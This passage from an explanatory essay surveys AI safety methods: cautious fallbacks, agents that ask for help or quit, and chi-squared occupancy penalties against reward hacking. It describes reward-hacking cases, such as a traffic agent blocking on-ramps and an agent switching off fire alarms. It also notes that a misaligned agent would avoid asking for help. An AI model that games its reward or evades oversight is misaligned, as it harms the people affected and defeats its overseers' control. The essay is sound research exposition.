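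Training can set a language model's fallback in the same way, as *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* showed. When the researchers paired "I don't know" with training questions the base model couldn't answer, Llama 2 7B declined more often as test questions became less familiar, which didn't happen when they paired it with the same number of randomly chosen questions. The paper also applied this method to reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers found that overestimated rewards did more damage than underestimated ones, so they trained reward models to avoid overestimating when a question was unfamiliar. Language models trained with these more conservative scores made fewer factual errors in biographies and plot summaries.

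A cautious fallback partly repairs the first link by replacing a bad guess about people with something usually harmless. Adding stories of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining data works similarly, by changing the character a model predicts. But the fallback fails when a strange input strongly resembles something familiar, and doing nothing can sometimes cause harm.

The fallback also does little to constrain an agent that is optimizing. Suppose it gives calling a supervisor a probability of 99% and spreads the other 1% evenly over ten other actions. Each of those ten has a probability of 0.1%, so an agent with a KL budget of 7 nats could take any one of them with certainty.

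### Detecting novelty and asking for help

*AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a 2026 research agenda by Plaut, argues that developers should accept that AI systems will face new situations, and train them to notice these and act cautiously. Training data often can't show what to do in them. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter can't know whether it may knock over a vase. It could ask, and one person could supervise many robots if they asked only when necessary.

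Noticing novelty was difficult even in a simple video game. In CoinRun, an agent learned to reach a coin at the right-hand end of every level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and kept running to the right. Plaut's group let the agent hand control to an expert and compared several rules for when to do so. Disagreement among an ensemble of networks worked no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. This is discouraging for approximating the pessimist with an ensemble, though the setting was very different from language.

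One of the two best rules was to ask for help when the agent's most likely action had a low probability. The other was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, so a request became more likely the longer a level took. Plaut notes that the second rule works only because running to the wall does no harm. If the wrong goal were dangerous, help would often come too late.

A much simpler approach, telling agents that they could quit a task, did better with language models. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested it on 12 models in 144 risky scenarios with simulated tools. Another language model rated each run's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

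| Added instruction | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| You may quit at any time | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| You must quit in these situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The second instruction listed situations such as being unable to rule out harm from every possible next action. The Gemini, Claude and GPT models improved most, by 0.64 points on average. The experiment didn't test a prompt that only told agents to be careful, so the option to quit may not account for all of the improvement. The tests also used models that follow instructions, which a base model doesn't do reliably.

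Plaut and colleagues also proved that an agent can perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreparable. The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, and that what it learns in one applies to others that are very similar. The twin hypothesis describes a person who violates the second assumption, for example by changing behaviour when an odometer reaches 100,000 miles. Ruling out such people makes learning possible, but it is a substantive assumption about human behaviour.

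In a related result, agents that cannot ask for help can explore cautiously outward from familiar situations and do nothing in very strange ones, as long as the rewards change gradually and the situations arrive independently of one another. Neither condition holds if the agent's own actions lead it into trouble.

When asking for help works, it repairs the first link by replacing a prediction with a real decision. It can also supply human judgement in situations that only an AI could be in, where there are no records of human conduct. But it doesn't repair the second link, because the person may be careless or mistaken. Optimization could also defeat the method. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably avoid asking, and intends the approach as part of training an agent, not as a way to catch one that is already deceptive.

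### Penalizing outcomes instead of actions

The usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies would take in the same state, but small differences in action can add up to a very different result. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump whose reward accounts for the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, yet the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

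Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches a state and takes an action there. They also replace KL with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, the average under the new policy of its probability ratio to the reference, minus one. For a single event with probability p under the reference and x under the new policy,

χ² = (x − p)² / [p(1 − p)]

The χ² divergence penalizes large probability ratios much more heavily than the KL divergence does. If one manager in a million switches off the fire alarms, an agent that does so on 9.5% of nights has a KL divergence of 1 nat but a χ² divergence of about 9,000. A χ² limit of 1 would restrict the agent to switching them off on 0.1% of nights. Errors in the reference still matter, because the same limit would allow 3.3% if an imitator wrongly put the managers' rate at 0.1%.

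Their main theorem uses the correlation r between the reward in training and the true value of outcomes, measured on the reference policy's behaviour:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [measured gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The measured and true gains are both in standard deviations. If r is 0.8, the measured gain is 2 and χ² is 4, the true gain is at least 1. If χ² is 25 and the other values stay the same, the lower bound falls to −1.25, so the agent may have made things worse.

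The researchers tested the method in four simulated environments with flawed rewards. The table shows the true score under each kind of training, and higher is better. Traffic and blood sugar scores are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
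| Blood sugar | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

In the traffic task, the unpenalized agent raised average speed by having its cars block the on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. The penalty on outcomes did best in all four rows, but each row shows the result at the best penalty strength, which the researchers found by measuring the true score. A developer who doesn't know the true score would have to choose the strength another way.

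The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language-model agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but they didn't test any such agents. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on their framework with robust optimization, which means optimizing for the worst case among several possibilities.

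Nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly in a complicated environment, so the method trains another network, a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's states from the reference's. The discriminator needs only samples, so the method might work without the imitator. For example, a company could compare the AI's nights in the warehouse with records of nights when people were in charge.

This would strengthen the third link by making it harder for an optimizer to reach a strange outcome through ordinary-looking steps. It wouldn't show whether people's usual outcomes are acceptable, and the first link would still fail in new situations. For example, no past record includes a night when a robot ordered parts for a second robot. Once that happens, everything the AI could do next, including switching the robot off, looks equally unlike the records.
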